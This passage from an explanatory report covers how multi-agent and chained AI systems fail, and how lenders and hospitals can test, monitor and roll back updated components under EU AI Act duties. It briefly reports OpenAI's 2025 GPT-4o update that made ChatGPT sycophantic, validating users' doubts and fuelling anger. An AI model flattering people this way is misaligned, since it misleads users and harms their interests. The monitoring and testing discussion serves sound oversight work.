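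Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these were not enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they concluded that better language models would not remove all the failures either, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group. The analogy is reasonable, but a 2025 classification of failures cannot show how later models will behave. A better model might notice a missing instruction and ask for it, but it could not recover a document that another agent never passed on.

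The classification also suits some teams better than others. The agents in Cemri and colleagues' study shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information and act for different people or organisations, as an applicant's agent and a lender's agent would. Some of their failures are missing from the classification because they can arise only when agents are separated like this. Others resemble failures in the classification but take on a different meaning, because an act that serves one client faithfully can be a failure for another. Losing a shared conversation history, which is in the classification, does not apply to agents that never had one.

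*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that interaction between agents can change how often existing failures occur as well as create new ones. Measuring that change requires a comparison with a single agent on the same tasks, and few such comparisons exist. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents, only two of which were mainly about coordination between agents.

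### The 17-fold claim

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. It tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and one of six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget.

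The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work to three agents and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

The best-known result from Kim and colleagues' study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, though it is easy to read that way. The single agent succeeded on an average of 46.6 percent of tasks, so it failed on 53.4 percent. A team that failed on every task would have less than twice as many failures.

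The 17.2 is what Kim and colleagues call a trace-level figure. They estimated it by analysing the tokens in the agents' logs, and it is meant to capture the extra work that failures of coordination cause. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report for each arrangement imply slightly lower factors:

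| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Average success | Failure rate compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The ratios in the last column come from overall averages, which may explain why they differ from the published range. On either calculation, the independent team failed somewhat more often than the single agent. The other three teams were about as reliable as the single agent on average, but the comparison varied widely between tasks.

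The figure of 17.2 is also poor evidence that errors spread from agent to agent. Independent agents send each other no messages, so one cannot adopt another's mistake. Kim and colleagues' own classification records no coordination failures for this arrangement, which is hard to reconcile with a 17-fold factor for the work that such failures cause. They also found that independent teams' rate of factual errors was only 4.6 percent higher than a single agent's. Teams in which agents checked each other's work had 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average.

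The trace-level factor by itself also did not help predict success once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other differences between the teams (p = 0.658). It had a significant negative effect in combination with a high single-agent score. But the analysis used one fixed value of the factor per team arrangement for all six benchmarks, so it had little power to separate error amplification from other differences between arrangements, such as those between independent and centralised teams.

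### When more agents help

The effect of replacing a single agent with a team varied across tasks much more than the averages show. The table lists the single agent's success rate and the relative change with a team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
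| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, the coordinator could divide the work so that no agent had to wait for another's conclusion. One agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The failure rate fell from 65 to 37 percent.

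In the Minecraft tasks, each action depended on the previous ones. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item in three turns. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. With independent agents, the failure rate rose from 43 to 83 percent.

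The tokens agents use to communicate partly explain these losses. Trials averaged about 4,800 tokens in every arrangement. A single agent took about 7 turns, with about 670 tokens for each, while a centralised team took about 28 turns, with only about 170 for each. The similar totals make the comparison fair on token use, but they also mean that some of the team's failures came from having fewer tokens per turn for reasoning, and not from errors passing between agents. The same team might do better with a larger token budget.

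Coordination also changed the kinds of error. A single agent omitted something, such as a fact that had come up earlier, in 16 to 25 percent of cases. A coordinator reduced omissions to 8 percent, and contradictions from between 12 and 19 percent to 9 percent. The hybrid team made more arithmetic errors because rounding errors passed from one agent to the next. Its agents also failed to coordinate in 12 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for the centralised team, because a second channel of communication gave them more opportunities to misunderstand each other.

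A single agent can also struggle with long tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research on web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50 percent of short tasks, but on less than 10 percent when the same tasks came within a long history. The agents still had the information they needed but often lost track of the goal. Dividing a long task among agents can keep each agent's history short, but the messages between them leave things out. Whether the division is worthwhile depends on how much each agent needs to know about the other parts of the task.

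Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that a team helps less when a single agent is already good. When the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse, which fits the results for planning and software repair. But the threshold doesn't reliably predict whether a team will help on an individual task. The single agent succeeded on 62.9 percent of office tasks, and the decentralised team improved on that by 5.6 percent. The centralised team did worse than the single agent on command-line tasks, even though the single agent succeeded only 34.4 percent of the time.

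Their formula for predicting success has similar limits. It explained about 37 percent of the variation in success across configurations held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 percent. The formula was better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87 percent of held-back configurations. The software and command-line benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so any single success rate on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

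Kim and colleagues' experiments with mixed teams suggest that the strongest model need not be the coordinator, even though a coordinator's error can reach every agent. On web research, a weaker coordinator with stronger workers did better than the reverse for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, for example, the success rate was 42 percent with the weaker coordinator and 37 percent with the stronger one. The gaps were only 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks, so chance could account for any one of them. The result is compatible with the danger of coordinator errors, because a task can depend mostly on the workers' searches when the coordinator makes no serious mistake.

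Kim and colleagues tested whether their findings held for three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded on 45 percent of tasks, and its best team reached 48 percent. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 percent with a team, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48 percent. The smaller gain for the strongest single agent fits the earlier pattern. But independent teams, which had done badly on this benchmark, slightly outperformed the single agent with both Gemini models. The formula predicted that a hybrid team would be the best choice for all three models and would succeed on 56 percent of tasks. The hybrid teams succeeded on 39 to 44 percent, and another arrangement did better with each model. All three models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so a company using either of those would have to do its own test of whether a team beats a single agent.

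## How chains are tested and monitored

Suppose the vendor of the lender's document model announces a new version. It reads payslips more accurately but gives lower forgery scores, so the lender's old threshold of 0.8 would let many more forgeries through. (All numbers about the lender are again invented.) The lender has several chances to notice this before the new version handles every application. Each safeguard misses some faults, and researchers have measured the effect of very few safeguards.

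### Pinning a version until the provider retires it

The lender can test an update before release only if it controls when the update takes effect. It can do this through version pinning, which means requesting one dated version of a model by name so that a newer one cannot replace it without warning. Pinning takes little effort to set up, but the provider can still change the servers and safety filters around the model.

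A pinned model version works only as long as the provider keeps it running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to that model fail. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. Some partner clouds that offer Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates.

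OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Users of GPT-4.1, which looks like a generally available model, got three months' notice on 14 October 2026. A customer's fine-tuned version of an OpenAI model shuts down with the original.

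The companies in the chain share the notice period. If the document model runs on another company's language model, and the vendor needs 40 of the 60 days to adapt its product, the lender has 20 days left for testing. Switching models may also require more than changing the model's name. For example, Anthropic's newer models return an error if a customer changes the temperature, a setting for randomness that older models accept. That error is at least easy to notice. Pinning replaces surprise changes with a larger change on a known date, which benefits the lender only if it uses the time to prepare.

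### Finding out who uses each output

The lender next has to know which systems the update can affect. A dependency register lists the users of every output and the settings that depend on its current version. For the document model, it might look like this:

| Output | Used by | Purpose | Check after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Credit model | Estimate the risk of default | Errors the model learned to correct |
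| Forgery score | Referral rule | Send files to reviewers | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Forgery score | Fraud department | Freeze accounts | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Monthly income | Marketing team | Choose whom to advertise to | Income bands |

The marketing team would probably be missing from a real register, because it takes the incomes from a log file and never told anyone. The lender could find such users by requiring a separate access key for each one and refusing requests without a key. This would take staff time and might break something useful that nobody knew about.

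*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) suggests filling the register automatically by scanning AI agents' configuration files whenever those files change. The system would also flag any agent whose configuration lists an unregistered upstream system. This would keep the register current, but it would find only the dependencies that developers had declared. No study seems to have measured how many failures a register prevents.

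### Putting limits on the output

The lender can then specify what each output must look like. It could require income to be a whole number of euros a month, before tax, without a thousands separator. It could also require that 4 to 6 percent of a fixed set of 10,000 payslips receive a forgery score above 0.8. The old version scores 4.9 percent of them above 0.8 and the new version 1.6 percent, so the update fails the check within minutes.

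Simple checks on a model's output take little compute. A format check would have caught the markers that GPT-4 began to put around its code in 2023. In a chain that reads income from payslips, a limit on the average income would probably catch a switch from pay before tax to pay after tax. But a new version of the model could pass every check if it made as many errors as the old version on different payslips.

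In this case, the failed check is a reason to lower the rule's threshold to 0.5, not proof that the update is bad. A vendor with hundreds of customers may also refuse to guarantee a range that suits only one of them. If so, the lender has to run the check itself and adapt.

### Replaying old cases and running a shadow copy

In an end-to-end replay, the lender sends stored applications through the whole chain twice, once with each version, and compares the final decisions. If the threshold stays at 0.8, the rule's overall accuracy still rises, so a lender that checks only accuracy would approve the update. It should also count newly wrong final decisions (negative flips at the end of the chain), separately for each kind of harm. It would then find at least 30 forgeries that the old chain stopped and the new one lets through. Counting errors in the document model's output would be less useful,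 because many of them never affect a decision.

The mammography study in Scotland is good evidence that replay can work, because it used stored examinations to find Mia's false alarms without affecting any patient. OpenAI recommends that customers do a simple form of replay before switching models, by sending representative requests to both and comparing the answers, speed and cost.

To replay old cases, the lender has to keep the original payslips, which contain private information, because the extracted incomes can't be used to test a new document model. Language models also need repeated runs, which can be expensive. At 50 runs per case, as in Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT versions, replaying 10,000 cases through two versions takes a million runs. The stored cases may also no longer resemble today's applicants.

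A shadow run addresses that last problem. The new version receives live applications alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its output. The lender also needs shadow copies of the credit model and the rule; otherwise it can compare only incomes and scores. Computing costs roughly double during the run, and someone has to examine the cases where the two chains produce different results.

If only the new chain would approve an applicant, however, the lender never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. A shadow run also can't show how reviewers would cope with the new version's referrals or how forgers would respond to the new version. There seem to be no published measurements of how many faults shadow runs catch.

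### Why rare harms escape these tests

If a harm occurs independently in a share p of cases, the probability that a test with n cases contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs with probability p in each case, a test needs about 3/p cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Suppose the new version causes a serious harm once in 100,000 applications. The lender receives 10,000 applications a day, so this would happen about 36 times a year. A replay of 10,000 cases would miss it 90 percent of the time. The lender would need 300,000 cases, or 30 days of shadow running, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example.

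Even that assumes people would recognise every harmful decision. Nobody gets hurt in a shadow run, so a person has to notice that a decision would have been harmful. If people notice only half of these decisions, the test needs 600,000 cases and takes 60 days, which is Anthropic's entire minimum notice period.

A test that finds no harm can therefore seem more reassuring than it is. If 10,000 cases contain no harm, the lender can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At the lender's volume, that could still mean about three harmful decisions a day.

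Targeted tests need far fewer cases. Suppose the harm falls only on applicants with two employers, who make up 1 percent of the total. If it occurs in 1 in 1,000 of their cases, 3,000 of their files would be enough. But the lender has to suspect that having two employers might cause a problem before it can choose those files.

### Releasing in stages and going back

When the tests look good, the lender can give the new version 1 percent of applications and increase the share in steps. This helps more when harm takes longer to discover. Suppose the update harms one applicant in 1,000, and each case takes 30 days to discover. With a full release, about 300 people would be harmed before the lender learned of the first case. At 1 percent, the first case would take longer to occur, but only about four people would be harmed before the lender found out. If the lender could recognise each harm immediately,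 a staged release would spare hardly anyone, because the lender would learn of the problem after about one case either way.

A small stage can also hide a problem that depends on volume. If the new version refers 8 percent of applications instead of 5, reviewers get three extra files a day at the 1 percent stage. After full release, they get 300 extra files a day and can't keep up.

Rollback means returning to the old version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please users, including by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. A provider can evidently reverse even a very large release within days, but users had already received three days of answers from the updated model.

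When the lender rolls back one part of a chain, it has to roll back everything it changed along with that part. If it restores the old document model but leaves the threshold at 0.5, it may refer many more honest applicants, since the old model gave genuine payslips scores of about 0.4 on average. The lender needs to store each old version with its matching settings. Rollback can't recover money already paid to forgers, and it works only while the vendor still offers the old model.

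### Alarms on the input distribution

Whatever the law requires after release, the lender will want an early warning that a component's inputs have changed. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). They divide an input into groups and compare each group's share when they developed the model, q_j, with its share now, P_j:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j).

A common rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one.

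Suppose the lender released the new document model without changing the threshold and monitors the forgery score in two groups, above 0.8 and the rest. The upper group shrinks from 4.9 to 1.6 percent of applications, and the other grows from 95.1 to 98.4 percent. The index is

(0.984 − 0.951) × ln(0.984/0.951) + (0.016 − 0.049) × ln(0.016/0.049) ≈ 0.001 + 0.037 = 0.038.

The alarm does not go off, although the chain now misses 40 forgeries a day instead of 10. It probably would go off if there were more groups below 0.8, because the scores of genuine payslips have also fallen a lot. The result depends heavily on where the lender sets the boundaries between groups.

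An alarm can also fire when there is little to worry about. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 customers. They reduced the share of people with no credit card from another provider from 50 to 30 percent and raised the share with one such card from 30 to 50 percent, which gave an index of about 0.20 for this input. They also made customers less risky in another respect, and the average risk of default barely moved, from 9.92 to 9.69 percent. A third input had an infinite index even though its underlying distribution had not changed, because a few customers happened to fall into a group that had been empty before and the formula then divides by zero.

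In another simulation, du Pisanie and colleagues shifted six inputs slightly, mostly towards riskier customers. All the finite index values stayed below 0.03, but the average risk rose to 10.67 percent, an increase of 75 defaults per 10,000 customers. The model might still predict these extra defaults correctly, so the rise in risk is not necessarily a model error.

The index can also miss real errors. If the document model mixes up files, 500 people who earn 3,000 may appear to earn 6,000, while 500 who earn 6,000 appear to earn 3,000. The share of people in each group stays the same, so the index is zero even though 1,000 decisions depend on a wrong income.

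When the alarm fires, someone has to find out why. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that checks everyone's record, which adds one enquiry to each file. The customers are no riskier than before, but a model that counts enquiries will rate them as riskier. The study excludes such changes in measurement, but an upstream update can cause them in a chain.

The index also depends on the amount of data. With k groups and m current cases, it averages about (k − 1)/m even when nothing has changed. At the 1 percent stage the lender has 100 applications a day, so with ten groups the average is 0.09, and a daily alarm set at 0.1 would go off about one day in three. Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because they flag very small changes when there is a lot of data. With 100,000 customers, one such test rejected stability when the share of men rose from 50 to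 50.5 percent.

The index is easy to compute, needs no outcome data and can reveal that something has changed. However, none of the measures that du Pisanie and colleagues reviewed shows how much a change affects the model's predictions. A lender should also track the rate of final decisions. In the Scottish study, a jump in the monthly recall rate led researchers to the software update.

### Waiting for outcomes

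The bank can check the credit model's predictions only by waiting to see which customers default. A bank often defines default as three missed payments within 12 months, so it can't fully assess a loan for a year. A small number of loans also makes the check less reliable. If the model predicts a 5 percent risk for each of 100 customers, the bank expects five defaults, but it would see nine or more about 6 percent of the time even if the predictions were correct.

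By the time the outcomes arrive, the lender may have replaced half the chain, so it needs to record the version of every component behind each decision. Some models are retired before a lender can evaluate them properly. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and retired it 14 months later. A lender that had used it from the start would by then have had full 12-month results only for loans made in the first two months.

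Missed first payments and complaints arrive sooner but provide less complete evidence. The lender can use them to decide when to investigate, even if they are not enough to determine whether the update made lending worse.

### Stops between stages

A stop holds an output until some condition is met. For example, the lender could wait overnight before paying out a loan, or suspend all payments if the daily referral rate falls by half. The update would trigger the second stop, because it cuts referrals by two thirds. Every stop delays honest customers, and a false alarm on a busy day could delay thousands.

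A delay helps only if somebody uses it. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a stop that failed in 2021. A Google program reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that consistently used less than its quota. The program received a figure that understated a critical service's use, and it calculated a quota far below what the service needed.

As a precaution, Google's software held such reductions for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the design included no alert about the pending change, so the delay did not help. When the delay ended, the software applied the reduction and caused a significant outage.

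### Looking for unsafe interactions

The tests described so far work best when the lender already has some idea of what could go wrong. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, is a method for finding unsafe interactions before they happen. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. They then look for scenarios that could lead to those unsafe actions.

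The method suits chains because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes, each AI can work exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the lender, they might be:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A required action is missing | The rule does not refer a forged payslip |
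| The action is wrong or inadequate | The fraud department freezes an honest customer's account |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The lender pays before the reviewer has opened the file |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | An account stays frozen after a reviewer has cleared the customer |

For each unsafe action, the analysts consider four types of cause. If a forgery goes unreviewed, the rule may be wrong, or it may have received a misleading score. Its referral may never have reached the review queue, or the queue may have received the referral but treated the document as genuine at the end of the day because nobody had opened it. Testing the document model would not reveal the last two causes.

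Each scenario can lead to a requirement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards for advanced AI should always match a model's actual abilities, and that the system should detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The lender could adapt this into a rule for its threshold. If the version of the document model differs from the one used to set the threshold, every application would go to a person until someone sets a new threshold. That would overwhelm the reviewers within hours, so the lender would do better to keep the old version running until it has tested the new one.

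The evidence for STPA comes mainly from companies and industries that use it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that later analyses each took weeks of engineering work and together found hundreds of scenarios.

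These results are encouraging, but the claim about prevented incidents is Google's own judgement in hindsight. Neither account compares STPA with another method given the same time, or shows how many of the scenarios would have happened. STPA also depends on an accurate diagram. If the analysts don't know that marketing uses the incomes, they will not ask what happens when those incomes change.

### Passing risk scores along the graph

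*Recursive Governance*, a proposal from July 2026, uses the dependency register as an automatic control. Narayanan and Nagaraj designed it for financial firms that use AI agents. The system gives each agent in the graph a basic risk score,

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T,

where I is the possible impact of an error (1 to 10), A is how much the agent does without human review (1 to 5), and T measures its access to tools, with a maximum of 20.

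The algorithm then makes two passes through the graph:

1. It runs each agent's own test and marks the agent as failed or provisionally validated.
2. It moves from upstream to downstream and calculates a combined score, R + 15 × (number of failed upstream agents) + 5 × (number of blocked upstream agents). It blocks any agent that passed its own test but has a failed or blocked agent anywhere upstream.

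Three agents from Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation form a simple chain, in which the trade-execution agent feeds the position monitor and the position monitor feeds the data retriever:

| Agent | Basic score | Own test | Combined score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution | 35.2 | Fail | 35.2 | Failed |
| Position monitor | 20.0 | Pass | 20.0 + 15 = 35.0 | Blocked |
| Data retriever | 3.2 | Pass | 3.2 + 15 + 5 = 23.2 | Blocked |

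Staff can use the combined score to see how seriously the failure affects an agent, but the score does not determine which agents to block. The penalties of 15 and 5 were chosen rather than estimated from data, so a score of 23.2 does not correspond to any particular probability of harm.

Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that when one agent fails, their algorithm blocks exactly those downstream agents that passed their own tests. In a simulation with 17 invented agents, they made the trade-execution agent fail, and the algorithm blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. This confirms that the program follows its rule, which the proof had already established, but does not show that the rule prevents harm in a real firm.

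The proposal also includes a monitor that compares an agent's recent written reasoning with examples from its validation. The simulation used random vectors in place of written reasoning and involved no language model. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose vectors the researchers had altered and none of the other ten, but the alterations were large. A more useful finding is that a common way of setting the alarm threshold would have flagged about 90 percent of unchanged high-risk agents, because it did not account for the difference in size between the validation and monitoring samples.

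Blocking everything downstream means that one false test result for the document model would stop the lender's whole chain, including any component that hardly depends on it. The graph also must not contain loops. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle known loops by treating each round as a separate agent, up to a fixed number of rounds. But a loop that runs through borrowers' behaviour would not appear in the graph.

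The algorithm's most serious gap is that it blocks downstream agents only when something upstream fails a test or drifts too far. Changing an agent's base model suspends that agent, but it can run again once it passes its new tests. The lender's new document model would pass because it is better at reading payslips, and the rule with the outdated threshold would remain validated. Narayanan and Nagaraj criticise existing practice for overlooking harm from agents that each pass their own tests, yet their algorithm doesn't test for it either. The lender could close this gap by marking every downstream component as unvalidated whenever an upstream version changes, and clearing it only after an end-to-end replay. Each update would then require a replay, even when the new version turned out to be harmless.

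## What regulators require when part of a chain changes

A careful lender reruns old applications through its whole chain before it accepts a new document model, but a less careful lender may do so only if a regulator can require it. Does anyone have to reassess the unchanged downstream components after an upstream component changes? And who has to act if the whole chain becomes riskier even though no component has changed?

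The answers differ by sector, and most are incomplete:

| Rules | Must anyone reassess an unchanged downstream system after an upstream change? | Who must act if the whole becomes riskier and no part has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unclear, and it may depend on whether the chain counts as one system | The provider of each high-risk system, through monitoring |
| US guidance for large banks | No fixed duty | The bank, but the guidance is not enforceable |
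| Bank of England, SS1/23 | Not automatically | The bank |
| US rules for medical devices | Not automatically | Each manufacturer, for its own device |

### A hospital with four vendors

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses an imaginary hospital to illustrate a difficulty with European law. The hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation. The second suggests doses of anaesthetic, more cautiously for high-risk patients. The third monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those rated high-risk. The fourth uses the third's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

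The first vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had described such updates in the documents for its original assessment, so this update probably does not trigger a new assessment. But the second and third systems may now receive ratings outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

For example, suppose the old version rated 25 percent of patients as high-risk and the new one rates 15 percent, with the patients ranked in the same order. The 10 percent no longer rated high-risk now get the looser alarm settings. The third vendor had tested those settings only on the healthiest 75 percent, and these patients are sicker. The alarm may come too late for some of them, even if the new ratings are more accurate.

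### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and systems that are part of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. It must show, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

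Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the law mainly moved deadlines and simplified procedures, and left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

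The EU AI Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Public authorities have a separate deadline.

Suppose the lender starts using its credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it. The vendor could then replace the document model ten times, changing the credit model's inputs each time. Because the credit model's own design would be the same, this exemption would still keep it outside the Act, unless the law treats the whole chain as one system.

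### Where one AI system ends

The three components of the lender's chain each have a different legal position when considered separately. The credit model is clearly high-risk. The referral rule probably isn't an AI system, because people wrote it by hand and the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that many automated decision systems fall outside the definition.

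The document model is harder to classify. The Act can exempt a system that only prepares material for a listed use, and reading an income from a payslip might qualify. The Act also excludes financial fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit scoring, and that exclusion might cover the forgery score. The vendor could therefore argue that its model is not high-risk, although both of its outputs affect who gets a loan.

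The Commission's draft would make this argument much weaker. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary for businesses, reports that under the draft, several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A component that would be exempt on its own can lose its exemption when combined in this way. In a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer called this one of the draft's more practically relevant clarifications. Without such a rule, a company could avoid the high-risk duties by splitting one system into several.

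The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The draft also covers only whether a system is high-risk, not whether a change to one component counts as a change to the whole combination. If the chain is one system, the new document model changes it, and the lender has to ask whether that change is substantial. The question doesn't arise if the credit model is a separate system, because the credit model itself hasn't changed.

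### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed.

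A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr points to the Commission's "Blue Guide" on product rules, which says a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

The definition starts from "a change to an AI system", so a new input distribution alone does not meet it. Here is how it might apply to the lender, although no court has ruled on such cases:

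| Event | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the document model, and the chain counts as one system | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| The vendor replaces the document model, and the credit model counts as a separate system | No new assessment of the credit model |
| The lender lowers the threshold for referrals from 0.8 to 0.5 | Unclear, unless the original assessment covered this change |
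| The fraud department starts freezing accounts on the basis of the forgery score | Possibly a new purpose |
| Advertising attracts more people with irregular earnings | No new assessment, because the system is the same |

Schnurr finds similar uncertainty in the case of a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. The retailer might use it for all vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. The vendor might also replace the language model inside it. It isn't obvious what regulators would require after any of these changes. Lowering the cut-off, for example, can change the risk without any change to the code or training data.

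If the provider's plan in the first assessment is broad, later updates need no new assessment, but a badly written plan would let harmful updates through. Suppose the lender's plan allows any new document model that reads at least 95 percent of payslips correctly. The version that gives lower forgery scores would pass, since it reads payslips better than the old one. A plan that also limited how many known forgeries the whole chain could miss would exclude this version.

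Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each add 0.3 percentage points to the chain's error rate, no single update looks serious, but together they add 3 points. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. This would help the lender only if someone compared the current chain with the one originally assessed, not just with last month's version.

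### What the vendor has to tell the lender

The lender can't assess an update it doesn't know about. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

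If the lender developed the credit model, the lender is its provider, and the document vendor is a supplier that must have such an agreement with the lender. But the Act does not specify what the agreement must include about updates. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies in a chain should notify each other. For example, a company that modifies another provider's system appears to have no direct duty to inform that provider.

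The lender would therefore be wise to ask for contract terms that give it notice of every new version, including those the vendor considers minor, and time to run the old and new versions on the same payslips. The vendor can't reliably judge which changes are minor for the lender, because it doesn't know where the lender has set its thresholds.

Article 25 also transfers responsibility when a company substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. That company becomes the provider of the resulting system, and the original provider has to cooperate with it. In the second case, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Schnurr notes that the duty to make a written agreement has no such exception, so a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses might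 still have to help if its product ends up inside a high-risk system.

If the document model runs on a general-purpose language model, the chain also includes that language model's developer. Article 53 requires the developer to give technical documentation to companies that build on the model, and to keep it up to date. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. However, the documentation goes to the document vendor and not necessarily to the lender. It also describes the language model in general, so it would not show that forged payslips now get lower forgery scores.

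The developer couldn't easily supply that information. Schnurr points out that a company that sells a language model online to thousands of customers may be unable to monitor how they all use it. Only the lender and its vendor know that the forgery score exists.

### When no component has changed

Article 72 of the AI Act, on monitoring after release, comes closest to addressing the second question. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. A provider that concludes its system no longer meets the requirements must correct, withdraw or disable it.

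Under this duty, the lender, as provider of the credit model, should fairly clearly notice if the incomes supplied by the document model have begun to distort its estimates of default risk, whether or not anyone has substantially modified any part of the chain. An upstream model that supplies one of the main inputs is surely relevant, although the words "where relevant" leave some room for argument.

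In the hospital, each vendor has to examine its own system's interactions. The ward monitor's vendor would have to consider the risk ratings that the monitor receives, but it may not know that another vendor has recalibrated them. The hospital can see the whole chain. As a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work), it must monitor each high-risk system according to the vendor's instructions, report serious risks, and stop using a system if necessary. These duties do not clearly require it to test the four systems together, so each party could fulfil its own duties without anyone comparing the ratings with the alarms.

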